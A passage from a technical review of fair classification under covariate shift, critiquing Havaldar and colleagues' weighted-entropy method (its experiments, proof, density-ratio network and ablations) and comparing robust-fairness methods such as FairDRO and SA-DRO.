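KLIEP and LSIF also performed worse than the weighted-entropy method throughout. The weighted-entropy method's advantage over LSIF reached 31% in error on Adult and a factor of 32.5 in the equalised odds gap on Drug. Havaldar and colleagues attribute the density-ratio methods' poor results to unstable weights, which the theory of importance weighting gives good reason to expect with so few target records.

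Their main evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They report that on Drug, the error of KLIEP and LSIF varied 20 to 40 times as much as that of their weighted-entropy method. The ratio is so large mainly because the weighted-entropy method's error hardly varied there. If the ratio refers to standard deviations, the error of KLIEP and LSIF varied by about 3 to 6 percentage points. The weighted-entropy method's error varied by 3.5 points on Arrhythmia and 3.7 on Communities and Crime.

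When only group 0 shifted, the weighted-entropy method had up to half the gap of other methods at a similar error on Adult and Arrhythmia. On Communities and Crime, the plain network and adversarial debiasing did about as well as the weighted-entropy method. The error axis for that dataset ran from about 6% to 14%, compared with about 30% to 60% when both groups shifted, so the choice of split changed the error far more than the choice among the better methods did. Shifting group 1 instead gave similar rankings.

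A separate table compares methods on Adult using accuracy parity. It is the only one that includes the weighted-entropy method alongside most of the others, and it omits RGD.

| Method | Gap in error rates, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weighted entropy with matching | 2.99 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 3.16 |
| KLIEP with matching | 4.42 |
| Plain network | 5.76 |
| Robust Fair | 6.09 |
| LSIF with matching | 6.68 |
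| Z-score adaptation | 11.13 |
| Robust Shift Fair | 11.85 |

Weighted entropy had an overall error of 14.8%, compared with 17.7% for the plain network and 20.8% for KLIEP. It improved on the plain network by about three points in error and nearly three in accuracy parity. Adversarial debiasing nearly matched weighted entropy on accuracy parity alone, and the table has no standard deviations to help judge whether the small difference is more than noise.

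Small test sets add further uncertainty. Suppose Arrhythmia's 180 target records divide evenly by sex and label, with 45 in each cell. A true-positive rate of 70% measured on 45 people has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points, which is larger than the weighted-entropy method's entire gap on that dataset (0.077). Methods scored on the same people share some of this noise, so their ranking is more reliable than the gaps, but a lead of about 0.03 is still small relative to the noise.

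Averaging over 50 runs helps only if the runs use different splits. The public code creates the split in a separate step before training, and the paper does not specify whether each run used a new split. If all 50 runs shared one, the standard deviations reflect only randomness in training.

### Is the classifier for Drug nearly constant?

An equalised odds gap of 0.002 would be remarkable for a classifier with an error of 33%, but a classifier can trivially achieve a gap this small by predicting the same class for everybody. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are then both 0 in every group or both 1 in every group, so the gap is exactly zero, and its error is the share of people in the other class.

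The small spread between runs also suggests that the networks gave almost everyone the same answer. The standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, or roughly one record out of about 750 in the target data. The same method varied by about 12 records on Adult and by more than 30 on Communities and Crime. Neural networks trained from different random starting points normally disagree about more than one person in 750.

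Two other observations fit this explanation. Havaldar and colleagues found that the method's results on Drug clustered around one point instead of forming a trade-off curve. Z-score adaptation, which failed on two other datasets, also did well on Drug, as it might if a trivial prediction scores well there. The weighted-entropy term could also push a model toward a trivial prediction, because the term is zero when the model predicts one class for everyone with full confidence.

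Either the share of each class among the target records or the fraction of people the model assigns to each class would settle the question, but the paper reports neither. If about 33% of target records belong to the less common class, the near-zero gap is probably weak evidence of fairness. The tenfold and larger advantages reported on Drug would then mostly reflect how close the rival methods came to assigning everyone to the same class.

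Havaldar and colleagues raise the same objection to a result on Communities and Crime, where an unweighted entropy term gave a smaller gap than their weighted one. They discount this result because the classifier was close to random.

### Tuning, and one point against a curve

Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much each method was tuned. Havaldar and colleagues searched over settings for adversarial debiasing, Robust Fair and Robust Shift Fair. For their own method, they chose the weights on entropy and matching separately for each dataset. The matching weight ranged from 0.0001 on Communities and Crime to 0.1 on Drug, a factor of 1,000.

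They give no settings for RGD, neither the clipping level nor the matching weight, and write only that they performed the same optimisation as for their own method. This could mean that they searched again for the best weights or that they reused the old ones. The difference could be decisive, because the weighted-entropy method's error on Adult rose sharply at high matching weights. A matching weight chosen to work alongside an entropy term may be quite wrong for RGD.

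The main plots also compare the methods unevenly. They show the weighted-entropy method as a trade-off curve, made up of the best models from several settings, but show every other method as a single point, described as its optimal performance. RGD with matching has a trade-off curve too, so a point behind the weighted-entropy curve shows only that one setting did worse. A different weight on matching might have done better.

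With target sets of a few hundred records, some settings will also score well by chance, and picking the front of best models after seeing the scores favors those settings. Averaging over 50 runs reduces this bias but does not remove the part that comes from a shared split.

### Which half of the combination is at fault?

If the combination really did do badly, the cause could be the robust loss, the matching penalty or their interaction. Separating these requires four models: average loss and RGD, each with and without matching. The plots include average loss without matching (the plain network) and RGD with matching, but not RGD alone.

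One of the paper's ablations provides the remaining result for Adult, average source loss plus matching. Setting the entropy weight to zero reduces the weighted-entropy method to this combination, which had an error of 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. KLIEP with matching had an error of 20.8%. Both are worse than the plain network's 17.7%, so the matching penalty may have raised the error on this dataset regardless of the source loss. If so, a poor result for RGD with matching would not be evidence against robust losses. It would suggest that RGD could not offset that increase, which is unsurprising given the cap on its weights.

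RGD was an odd choice to represent robust training here. Kumar and colleagues place it in a line of DRO research that uses small sets of distributions to improve average performance on new data. They distinguish this from research that uses large sets and aims at fairness and good performance on the worst-off cases. A test of whether robustness and matching can work together would more naturally start with the large-set methods, particularly group DRO, since the bank knows each applicant's group. Havaldar and colleagues tested neither group DRO nor an unclipped KL or Wasserstein method.

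Group DRO would have its own difficulty, because it cannot supply inputs that a group's source records lack, and the split at $\gamma=10$ may remove most of them. Even so, we can't infer its performance from the result for RGD. The experiment also doesn't show that combining robustness with fairness fails in general. Robust Fair combines them differently, and it was among the methods closest to the weighted-entropy method on Adult and had a slightly lower error than that method on Communities and Crime.

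The ablations did not include RGD with matching. Havaldar and colleagues compared their method only with z-score adaptation when they varied the size of the shift, and only with z-score adaptation and Robust Shift Fair when they varied the number of target records. RGD with matching might have done better with a milder shift, or with several hundred target records instead of 50, and a bank with an online service would soon have several hundred applications.

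Repeating the test should take little compute with datasets of this size. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) explain in the instructions for their public code how to generate both the symmetric and asymmetric splits and run a model on them. The instructions do not cover RGD, so anyone repeating that part would have to find its settings in the code or choose new ones.

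## Weighted entropy on target data, its derivation and its ablations

Havaldar and colleagues derived their weighted-entropy penalty from importance weighting. They designed it to avoid that method's main weakness, that a few source records can get very large weights.

### Why importance weights are unstable

Importance weighting relies on an identity that holds under covariate shift, with $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$ as the density ratio of target to source:

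$$\mathbb E_T[\ell]=\mathbb E_S[w\,\ell].$$

With exact weights, the estimate of the target loss is therefore right on average, but it can vary a lot from sample to sample. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, the variance of each weighted loss is at most $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$, and that $n$ weighted records have an effective sample size of about $n/\mathbb E_S[w^2]$.

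A kind of applicant with share $s$ of the source and share $t$ of the target gets the weight $t/s$, so it adds $s(t/s)^2=t^2/s$ to the mean squared weight. Halving its share of the source doubles that contribution. In the example with six kinds of applicant, each new kind had $t=0.25$ and $s=0.001$ and so added 62.5, which is why 1,000 records were worth only about eight.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give cases in which more data barely helps. If source and target are normal distributions, the mean squared weight is finite only when the ratio of the source's standard deviation to the target's is more than about 0.71. They trained classifiers with importance weighting on two-dimensional data. At a ratio of 0.75, the error fell fairly quickly, but at 0.3 it was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points. When the source's standard deviation is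 a tenth of the target's, the weight of the most extreme record in a sample of $n$ grows roughly as $n^{0.99}$, so its influence hardly shrinks as the sample grows.

Raising the ratio to a power between 0 and 1, as Kepplinger and Vidyashankar do, reduces the variance but adds some bias. Nobody knows the best power in advance, so Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a model at each of several powers and average the models. They also point out that weighting is unnecessary if the model is flexible enough to describe the true relationship everywhere. Every power then leads to the same answer with unlimited data, and average-loss training is the most stable choice. Weighting matters when the model can fit some kinds of people better only by fitting others worse.

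### The bound, step by step

These methods all use the target records only to calculate weights, whereas the weighted-entropy method applies a penalty to the predictions on those records.

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ and $\hat p(y\mid x)$ for the model's. The expected loss at $x$ and the entropy of the prediction there are

$$c(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\hat p(y\mid x),\qquad H(x)=-\sum_y \hat p(y\mid x)\log\hat p(y\mid x).$$

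Entropy is what the expected loss would be if the model's probabilities were correct. It is zero for a fully confident prediction and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for a 50% prediction, and calculating it requires no labels. Let $r(x)=P_S(x)/P_T(x)$ be the density ratio of source to target, which is the reciprocal of $w$.

The target loss is $R_T=\mathbb E_T[c]$, and the source loss is $R_S=\mathbb E_S[c]=\mathbb E_T[r\,c]$. Subtracting one from the other gives an exact identity:

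$$R_T=R_S+\mathbb E_T[(1-r)\,c].$$

For any $r$, $1-r\le e^{-r}$, and $c$ is never negative, so

$$R_T\le R_S+\mathbb E_T[e^{-r}c].$$

The remaining obstacle is $c$, which depends on the unknown labels. Suppose the model never underestimates a label's probability by more than a factor $\varepsilon$, so that $p(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon\,\hat p(y\mid x)$ for both labels and every target input. Multiplying both sides by $-\log\hat p(y\mid x)$, which is not negative, and adding over the labels gives $c\le\varepsilon H$. Therefore

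$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_T[e^{-r}H].$$

The published proof takes the last two steps in the opposite order, and its intermediate line, $R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_T[(1-r)H]$, can be false. Where $r$ exceeds 1, replacing $c$ with the larger $\varepsilon H$ lowers the product with $1-r$ instead of raising it.

Suppose 90% of the bank's old applicants and 50% of its new ones are of a familiar kind, and the rest are of an unfamiliar kind. The smallest valid $\varepsilon$ is then $0.5/0.1=5$. Half of each kind repays, but the model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for the familiar kind and 90% for the unfamiliar kind, which gives a source loss of 0.74 and a target loss of 0.95. The intermediate line is therefore false, since it bounds the target loss by 0.01. The final bound of 1.70 is loose but correct.

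### What the weight does

The factor $e^{-r}$ never exceeds 1, so no record can dominate as it can under importance weighting. It is close to 1 where source records are scarce, 0.37 where the two populations are equally dense, and 0.05 where the source is three times as dense. In the worked example, well-paid members of group 1 get a weight of 0.996 and members of group 0 get 0.17.

The bound also holds for inputs that the source lacks, where importance weighting fails, so it does not need Havaldar and colleagues' assumption that the two populations overlap everywhere. At a missing input, $r$ is zero and the penalty has full weight, but there are no source records there to help keep $\varepsilon$ small.

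With no shift, $r$ is 1 everywhere and the exact correction $(1-r)c$ is zero, but the entropy penalty keeps 37% of its strength. If 75% of some kind of applicant repays and the entropy term has a weight of 1, the combined objective is lowest at a prediction of 83%. Robust training has the opposite effect and lowered the same prediction to 63% in the earlier example.

The derivation assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in the source and target populations, but the definition of covariate shift only fixes $P(Y\mid X,A)$. Suppose 80% of high earners in group 0 repay and 60% in group 1. If nearly all high earners in the source population come from group 0 and half of those in the target population come from group 1, the repayment rate among high earners drops from about 80% to 70%, although neither group's rate has changed. Defining $r$ over inputs and group together repairs the proof, but the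 published algorithm estimates $r$ without using the group.

### Learning the ratio

With 50 target records and up to 279 features, the researchers could not estimate the two densities separately. They trained a small network $F_w$ to output $r$ directly, subject to two conditions that the true ratio always satisfies:

$$\mathbb E_T[F_w]=1,\qquad \mathbb E_S[1/F_w]=1.$$

The full objective is

$$\min_{g,h}\,\max_{F_w}\;\hat R_S+\lambda_1\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-F_w(g(X_i))}H(X_i)+\lambda_2\,L_W(D_T),$$

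where $\hat R_S$ is the average source loss, $m$ is the number of target records, and the weight $\lambda_1$ stands in for the unknown $\varepsilon$. Training has two stages:

1. For 15 epochs (passes through the training data), the classifier learns from the source loss alone. This is meant to bring its predictions near the truth, and so keep $\varepsilon$ small, before the entropy term has any influence.
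2. For another 35 epochs, two updates alternate. The ratio network takes a step that increases the weighted entropy, with a squared penalty for violating either condition. The classifier then takes a step that reduces the whole objective, treating the ratio network's outputs as fixed.

Havaldar and colleagues write that this process implicitly drives the weights towards the true density ratios. The two conditions alone cannot ensure this, because a network that outputs 1 for everyone satisfies both. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar applicants, the only solutions are a weight of 1 for everyone and the true ratios, 1.8 and 0.2. With three or more kinds of applicant, there are generally infinitely many solutions. The maximisation step then selects the solution with the largest weighted entropy, which need not be the true ratios.

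Enabe and Provasi draw the same distinction for their ratio networks. Normalisation guarantees only that the re-weighted source is a probability distribution. To recover the true ratio, they add a least-squares criterion that is minimised by the true ratio, given a sufficiently flexible network and unlimited data.

As evidence that their network works, Havaldar and colleagues show that its outputs are mostly below 1 for target records and mostly above 1 for source records, so it tells the two populations apart. They created the shift with a known formula and could have compared the outputs with ratios calculated from it, but they report no such comparison.

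The ratio network takes the representation $g(X)$ as input rather than $X$. This lowered the equalised odds gap from 0.095 to 0.075 on Adult, from 0.134 to 0.077 on Arrhythmia and from 0.369 to 0.328 on Communities and Crime, but error on Arrhythmia rose from 27.1% to 29.7%. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a reason why using the representation may help. A ratio computed from the representation is the average of the true ratio over all inputs that share that representation, and averaging reduces the variance of the weights even if the true ratios are known. But averaging can hide the shift, as it did under the reversed mapping in the worked example, where the ratio was 1 everywhere.

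### Two bounds on sampling error

Havaldar and colleagues compare how accurately a finite sample measures each objective. They assume a choice among $K$ models, losses between 0 and 1, and exact density ratios. For importance weighting, the true target loss exceeds the estimate by at most

$$\frac{2M\ln(K/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb E_S[w^2]\ln(K/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $M$ is the largest weight and $n$ the number of source records. This is the form that Cortes and colleagues proved. Havaldar and colleagues print the variance of the weights in place of $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$, which is larger by one. Their version would make the square-root term vanish when there is no shift, and that is too good to be true for an ordinary sample.

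For the weighted-entropy objective, the corresponding margin, with probability $1-2\delta$, is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{n}}+2\lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{m}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+3\lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The number of target records appears instead of $M$ and $\mathbb E_S[w^2]$, and this is the sense in which the method avoids the variance of importance weighting. The following example uses 1,000 models, 1,000 source records, 50 target records, $\lambda_1=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

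| Objective and shift | Margin |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting, mild shift ($M=5$, mean squared weight 2) | 0.23 |
| Importance weighting, shift in the worked example | 3.2 |
| Weighted entropy, any shift | 2.0 |

The weighted-entropy objective cannot exceed 2 under these assumptions, so a margin of 2.0 is almost uninformative. The 50 target records account for 1.6 of that margin. With 1,000 target records, the margin would be 0.73. Importance weighting would also need target records to estimate its ratios, as Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge, but its margin here omits the error from that estimation.

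The two margins also concern different quantities. The importance-weighted objective equals the target loss on average, whereas the weighted-entropy objective is a surrogate that bounds the target loss only if $\lambda_1$ is at least $\varepsilon$. If $\lambda_1$ is smaller, the target loss could be far higher than the surrogate, even when the surrogate is estimated precisely from a sample.

### The ablations

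The researchers trained their method with and without the entropy term to isolate its effect, keeping the matching penalty in both cases. They shifted only group 0. Standard deviations over 50 runs are in brackets.

| Dataset | Error without entropy, % | Error with entropy, % | Gap without entropy | Gap with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 28.6 (3.1) | 27.6 (3.0) | 0.080 (0.032) | 0.071 (0.037) |
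| Drug | 35.9 (3.4) | 31.9 (0.2) | 0.076 (0.043) | 0.006 (0.013) |

On Arrhythmia, both differences are less than twice their standard errors, even if all 50 runs were independent, so the entropy term may have made no difference there. The result for Drug looks much stronger, but it adds to the suspicion that the classifier predicts the same class for nearly everyone. The number of errors varied between runs by about 26 target records without the entropy term and by one or two with it. The term therefore seems to have made the networks agree so closely, as it would if it drove them all to the same constant prediction.

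Adult provides better evidence. The next table varies the weight on entropy while the weight on matching stays at 0.01.

| Weight on entropy | Error, % | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8 (8.6) | 0.131 |
| 0.001 | 22.0 (6.6) | 0.126 |
| 0.005 | 20.5 (6.7) | 0.129 |
| 0.01 | 20.9 (7.8) | 0.129 |
| 0.1 | 14.6 (1.3) | 0.104 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 (1.3) | 0.075 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came between weights of 0.01 and 0.1, where the variation between runs also fell sharply. The gap kept shrinking up to the largest weight. Havaldar and colleagues warn that a very strong entropy term can hurt, but they tested no weight above 1.

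The missing comparison is in the earlier sweep over matching weights on Adult. Entropy without matching had an error of 15.0% and a gap of 0.091, while matching without entropy had 23.8% and 0.131. On this dataset, the entropy term, which was intended for accuracy, improved equalised odds more than the fairness penalty did. Adding matching to entropy lowered the gap from 0.091 to 0.075 without reducing accuracy.

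The last comparison, on the Communities and Crime dataset, tests the factor $e^{-r}$ by removing it, so that every target record's entropy counts in full.

| | Error, % | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted entropy | 45.8 (12.9) | 0.204 (0.194) |
| Weighted entropy | 34.3 (4.5) | 0.359 (0.074) |
| Unweighted entropy with matching | 45.7 (13.1) | 0.201 (0.200) |
| Weighted entropy with matching | 35.5 (3.7) | 0.328 (0.073) |

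Weighting cut the error by about a quarter. (The paper gives the last error as 35.5% here and 34.5% elsewhere.) But removing the weighting factor both changes which records matter most and makes the penalty stronger overall, by up to 2.7 times. A cleaner test would have scaled the unweighted penalty down to the same total strength as the weighted one.

Even the better error rate is unimpressive. The label marks communities above the 70th percentile for violent crime, so a classifier that always predicts a low rate would be wrong on about 30% of the full dataset and have no equalised odds gap. The paper does not report the share of high-crime communities in the shifted target, which may differ.

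The researchers also varied the number of target records on Adult. More records lowered both the error and the gap, but the error soon levelled off. They explain that the true class becomes increasingly hard to infer in regions far from the labelled data.

### Confident mistakes

The bound is weakest where the model is confidently wrong. The table covers applicants whose outcome is certain, for different values of the probability that the model assigns to that outcome.

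| Probability given to the true label | Loss | Entropy | Smallest valid $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.33 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.056 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.008 | 1,000 |

As the prediction gets worse, the loss rises and the entropy falls. The theorem holds only because $\varepsilon$ grows fast enough to compensate. However, training replaces $\varepsilon$ with the fixed number $\lambda_1$, so a model can reduce the penalty by becoming more certain of a wrong answer. Reducing the entropy of a prediction moves it away from 50%, towards whichever answer the model already favours.

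The chosen weights don't satisfy the theorem's condition either. Because the true and predicted probabilities both add up to 1, $\varepsilon$ can never be below 1, and it equals 1 only if every prediction is exactly right. The researchers set $\lambda_1$ to 1 on Adult, 0.1 on Drug, 0.01 on Arrhythmia and 0.005 on Communities and Crime. The last three values are below 1, so on those datasets the theorem doesn't guarantee for any model that the training objective is an upper bound on the target loss. The theorem motivates the form of the penalty, but the support for using it comes from the experiments.

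Havaldar and colleagues checked the size of $\varepsilon$. They trained one classifier on the training data and another on the target data, treated the second as the truth, and compared the two sets of predicted probabilities. A limit of $\varepsilon=5$ held for all but at most four records in each comparison. But they made the comparison on validation records split from the source data. The theorem requires the limit to hold for target inputs, and the model is most likely to be badly wrong on those that differ from the source. They also used a classifier trained without the entropy term, and that term can itself increase $\varepsilon$.

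In the worked example, entropy does not distinguish the right mapping from the reversed one, because the head predicts every new applicant's label with near certainty under both.

### When entropy minimisation helps, harms or collapses

*Tent* (2020) introduced entropy minimisation to adapt a trained model to unlabelled data in deployment. Havaldar and colleagues present their bound as a justification for such methods. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and includes both large average gains and outright failures.

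Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested Tent on small photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Averaged over the 75 conditions, Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Little of this gain came from minimising entropy, because Tent also recomputes the network's normalising statistics from the new images, and that step alone raised accuracy by 12.2 points. The z-score adaptation that did badly on Adult and on Communities and Crime is a version of the same step. Each of the three adaptation methods in the study did worse than the unadapted model in six or seven conditions, mainly where the corruption was mild and the model was already accurate.

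Low entropy is also a poor guide to which adapted model is most accurate. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an entropy-based method on blurred photographs five times, changing only the random seed. Final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. They propose adapting several versions of the model at once, training them to differ from one another, and averaging their predictions, which improved accuracy by one to four points in most settings.

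Filtering out uncertain predictions does not remove all the mistakes. In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the images that a leading method selects for entropy minimisation. The model's prediction was correct for only about 60–70% of them, and the method reinforced the errors on the rest. They propose increasing the entropy of predictions that are probably wrong. They identify these as predictions that stay the same when the image's patches are shuffled, which should destroy its content, and change when only its style changes. Neither test has an obvious equivalent for loan applications.

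The worst failure is collapse, where the model ends up giving the same answer for every input. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a bias that exists before adaptation begins. The shift moves some members of one class across the decision boundary, into the cluster of another class. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster and draws in more borderline cases, which increases the bias at the next step.

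They trained a tumour detector on images from one hospital and adapted it to others. At each of the two hospitals in the table, about half the images are normal.

| Hospital | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 100% |

The same objective nearly corrected a moderately biased classifier but made a severely biased one useless. Nielen and colleagues prevent this failure by dividing each image's entropy by the share of images that the model currently assigns to the same class, so that the dominant class does not control the updates. Averaged over all pairs of hospitals, balanced accuracy was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with their correction. The correction counteracts skewed predictions even when the skew is right, as it would be if 90% of the bank's new applicants really would repay.

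The factor $e^{-r}$ offers no such protection, because it depends on how common an input is in each population and not on the predicted class. The unweighted runs on Communities and Crime look like partial collapse, with error near 46%, a large spread between runs and a smaller average gap. The weighted runs on Drug may have collapsed more completely. Havaldar and colleagues have a safeguard that Tent lacks, because they keep training on labelled source records throughout, so a constant prediction would raise the source loss. The size of that rise depends on how well the source records can be predicted, and the source loss gives little information about regions where those records are scarce.

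Tabular data may make collapse more likely. *AdapTable* (2024) measured the entropy of predictions from four network designs on six tabular datasets and found consistently high uncertainty on most of the datasets. The paper links this to earlier findings that minimising entropy on very uncertain predictions can produce exploding gradients and collapse. In lending, much of that uncertainty is real. A correct predicted probability of 60% has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum, and reducing it requires more confidence than the data support.

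## Experiments that combine robustness and fairness in other ways

Havaldar and colleagues tested one robust loss with one fairness penalty, and they applied the robust loss only to prediction errors on the source data. Other researchers have combined robustness and fairness differently, mostly with methods in which the worst case ranges over demographic groups. In some methods the worst case applies to the fairness measure itself, and Rezaei and colleagues tie it to the target data. Several of these combinations improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, though not all of the tests involved a distribution shift.

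### A fairness penalty rewritten as group weights

Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) showed in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* that a fairness penalty and a robust loss over groups can be the same thing. Their method, FairDRO, aims for equal accuracy across groups among people with the same true label, which is equalised odds when there are two labels.

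Let $e_a^y$ be the error rate in group $a$ among people with label $y$, and let $m$ be the number of groups. For each label separately, an adversary chooses group weights $q_a^y$ that sum to one and lie in a chi-squared ball around equal weights:

$$\min_F\;\frac12\sum_{y}\;\max_{q^y}\;\sum_a q_a^y\,e_a^y\qquad\text{subject to}\quad m\sum_a\Big(q_a^y-\frac1m\Big)^2\le\rho.$$

Unlike the weights in group DRO, these can be negative. To find the maximum, write each weight as $1/m$ plus a deviation. The deviations sum to zero, so the inner sum is the average error $\bar e^{\,y}$ plus the deviations multiplied by $e_a^y-\bar e^{\,y}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when the deviations are proportional to those differences, which gives

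$$\bar e^{\,y}+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_a(e_a^y)}.$$

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the difference between the error rates, so the worst case equals the average error plus $\tfrac{\sqrt\rho}{2}|e_0^y-e_1^y|$. Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising the average error with a penalty on the equalised odds gap. With more groups the match is only approximate, because the ratio of the standard deviation to the largest gap depends on how the error rates are spread. (The paper's corollary gives the penalty's constant as between $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2\,m$. Its own proof implies the reciprocals of these numbers, but the slip only rescales $\rho$.)

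In the first section's example, the bank's model refused 10% of repayers in group 0 and 30% in group 1. It approved 15% of defaulters in group 0 and 50% in group 1. FairDRO would weight these errors as follows.

| $\rho$ | Weight on group 0 | Weight on group 1 | Worst-case error, repayers | Worst-case error, defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 32.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 41.3% |
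| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 40% | 67.5% |

At $\rho=1$, FairDRO is group DRO applied within each label. When $\rho>1$, group 0's weight is negative, so an extra mistake in group 0 lowers the objective and training encourages levelling down. Jung and colleagues present negative weights as an advantage because such weights penalise the high-accuracy group more aggressively and allow a wider range of trade-offs.

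Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. The model trains on batches with equal numbers of records from every combination of group and label. After each pass through the data, the algorithm measures the error rates on all training records and moves the weights part of the way to their new worst-case values. These steps shrink during training because the weights oscillated without this reduction.

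Jung and colleagues compared FairDRO with nine other fairness methods and reported the results mainly as trade-off curves. FairDRO had the best curves on Adult, COMPAS and CivilComments, a set of online comments used to test toxicity detection. On UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs with four ethnic groups, one of the other methods reached higher accuracy than FairDRO by also learning from a second network. Accuracy here is an average over all combinations of group and label, so the curves do not show the share of people each model classified correctly.

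In an ablation especially relevant to the simple combination, the researchers dropped the weights and penalised the gap directly, using differences in cross-entropy as a proxy for differences in error rates. The trade-off was worse on every dataset in the ablation. Using a single set of weights for all combinations of group and label, instead of a separate set for each label, also did worse on every dataset except Adult. The same fairness goal can thus work better or worse depending on how it is built into training, which is a reason not to judge all combinations by RGD with a Wasserstein penalty.

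FairDRO uses no target data, and these experiments included no deliberate shift. FairDRO would also give too little weight to the two well-paid members of group 1 in the worked example with six kinds of applicant. Each belongs to a cell of 50 records with the same group and label, and FairDRO gives every record in a cell the same weight. Their records would count 10 times as much as under average loss at $\rho=1$ and 15 times as much at $\rho=4$, but they would need to count 250 times as much to match the target.

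### Worst-case group proportions

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, showed that a demographic parity penalty favours whichever group makes up most of the data, and used robustness to correct this.

Take the earlier example in which the bank knows exactly who will repay, 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, and suppose that 80% of applicants belong to group 0. If the bank approves a share $q$ of each group, with $q$ between 10% and 30%, its overall error is

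$$0.8\,(0.3-q)+0.2\,(q-0.1).$$

The error falls as $q$ rises, so the most accurate choice is 30%, group 0's own repayment rate, and all the errors are in group 1. If group 1 were the majority, the most accurate share would drop straight to 10%, and all the errors would be in group 0.

Lei and colleagues proved this in general for outcomes that the data fully determine. Under exact parity, the most accurate classifier gives every group the label distribution of the group that makes up more than half the data. If the constraint allows a parity violation of $\epsilon$ and the majority's share is $\tfrac12+\delta$, every group's predictions are within a total variation distance of $(\tfrac12+\tfrac1{4\delta})\,\epsilon$ from that distribution. The factor multiplying $\epsilon$ is 1.3 for a majority of 80% but 25.5 for a majority of 51%, so the bound is informative only when one group makes up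 well over half the data.

The effect was extreme in one test on CelebA. The task was to classify celebrities as male or female, and the groups were blond people, who made up 80% of the data, and everyone else. A parity penalty raised the share of non-blond people classified as female from 57% to 99% but hardly changed overall accuracy.

Their remedy, SA-DRO (sensitive attribute-based DRO), minimises the worst penalised loss over a range of group proportions:

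$$\min_F\;\max_{Q_A:\,d(Q_A,P_A)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{Q_A\,P_S(X,Y\mid A)}[\ell_F]+\lambda\,D(\hat Y,A).$$

Here $P_A$ denotes the groups' shares of the source data, $Q_A$ denotes the adversary's alternative shares, and $D$ measures how strongly decisions depend on group. The distribution of inputs and labels within each group stays fixed. Training alternates between updating the classifier to lower this objective and updating $Q_A$ to raise it.

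In the loan example, approving 30% remains the best choice under the robust term until the adversary can make group 1 the majority. The best choice then becomes approving 20%, with an error rate of 10% in each group. If $d$ is the chi-squared divergence with $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, making group 1 the majority requires a radius above 0.56.

The experiments showed a similar move to the midpoint. The table gives the results for neural networks on COMPAS, where the groups are white and non-white defendants, and on Adult, where they are women and men. The researchers sampled both datasets so that non-white defendants made up 80% of the training and test records in COMPAS, and men made up 80% in Adult.

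| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Negative predictions, majority | Negative predictions, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, average loss | 68.0% | 0.287 | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 66.8% | 0.027 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, SA-DRO | 66.0% | 0.009 | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Adult, average loss | 85.1% | 0.183 | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 83.2% | 0.023 | 75.0% | 77.3% |
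| Adult, SA-DRO | 82.5% | 0.012 | 83.4% | 84.6% |

On COMPAS, the average-loss model predicted that 25% of white defendants would reoffend. The parity penalty doubled this to 51% and left the figure for other defendants at 54%. With SA-DRO, both figures were about 38%, and accuracy fell by a further 0.8 points. The table has no error rates by group, so it doesn't show whether SA-DRO distributed mistakes more evenly.

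A second experiment did involve a shift in group proportions. It used federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their records. Lei and colleagues divided 12,000 training records from the Adult dataset equally among four clients. Women made up 80% of the first client's records and 20% of each other client's, or 35% overall. Each client's test data had the same proportions as its training data.

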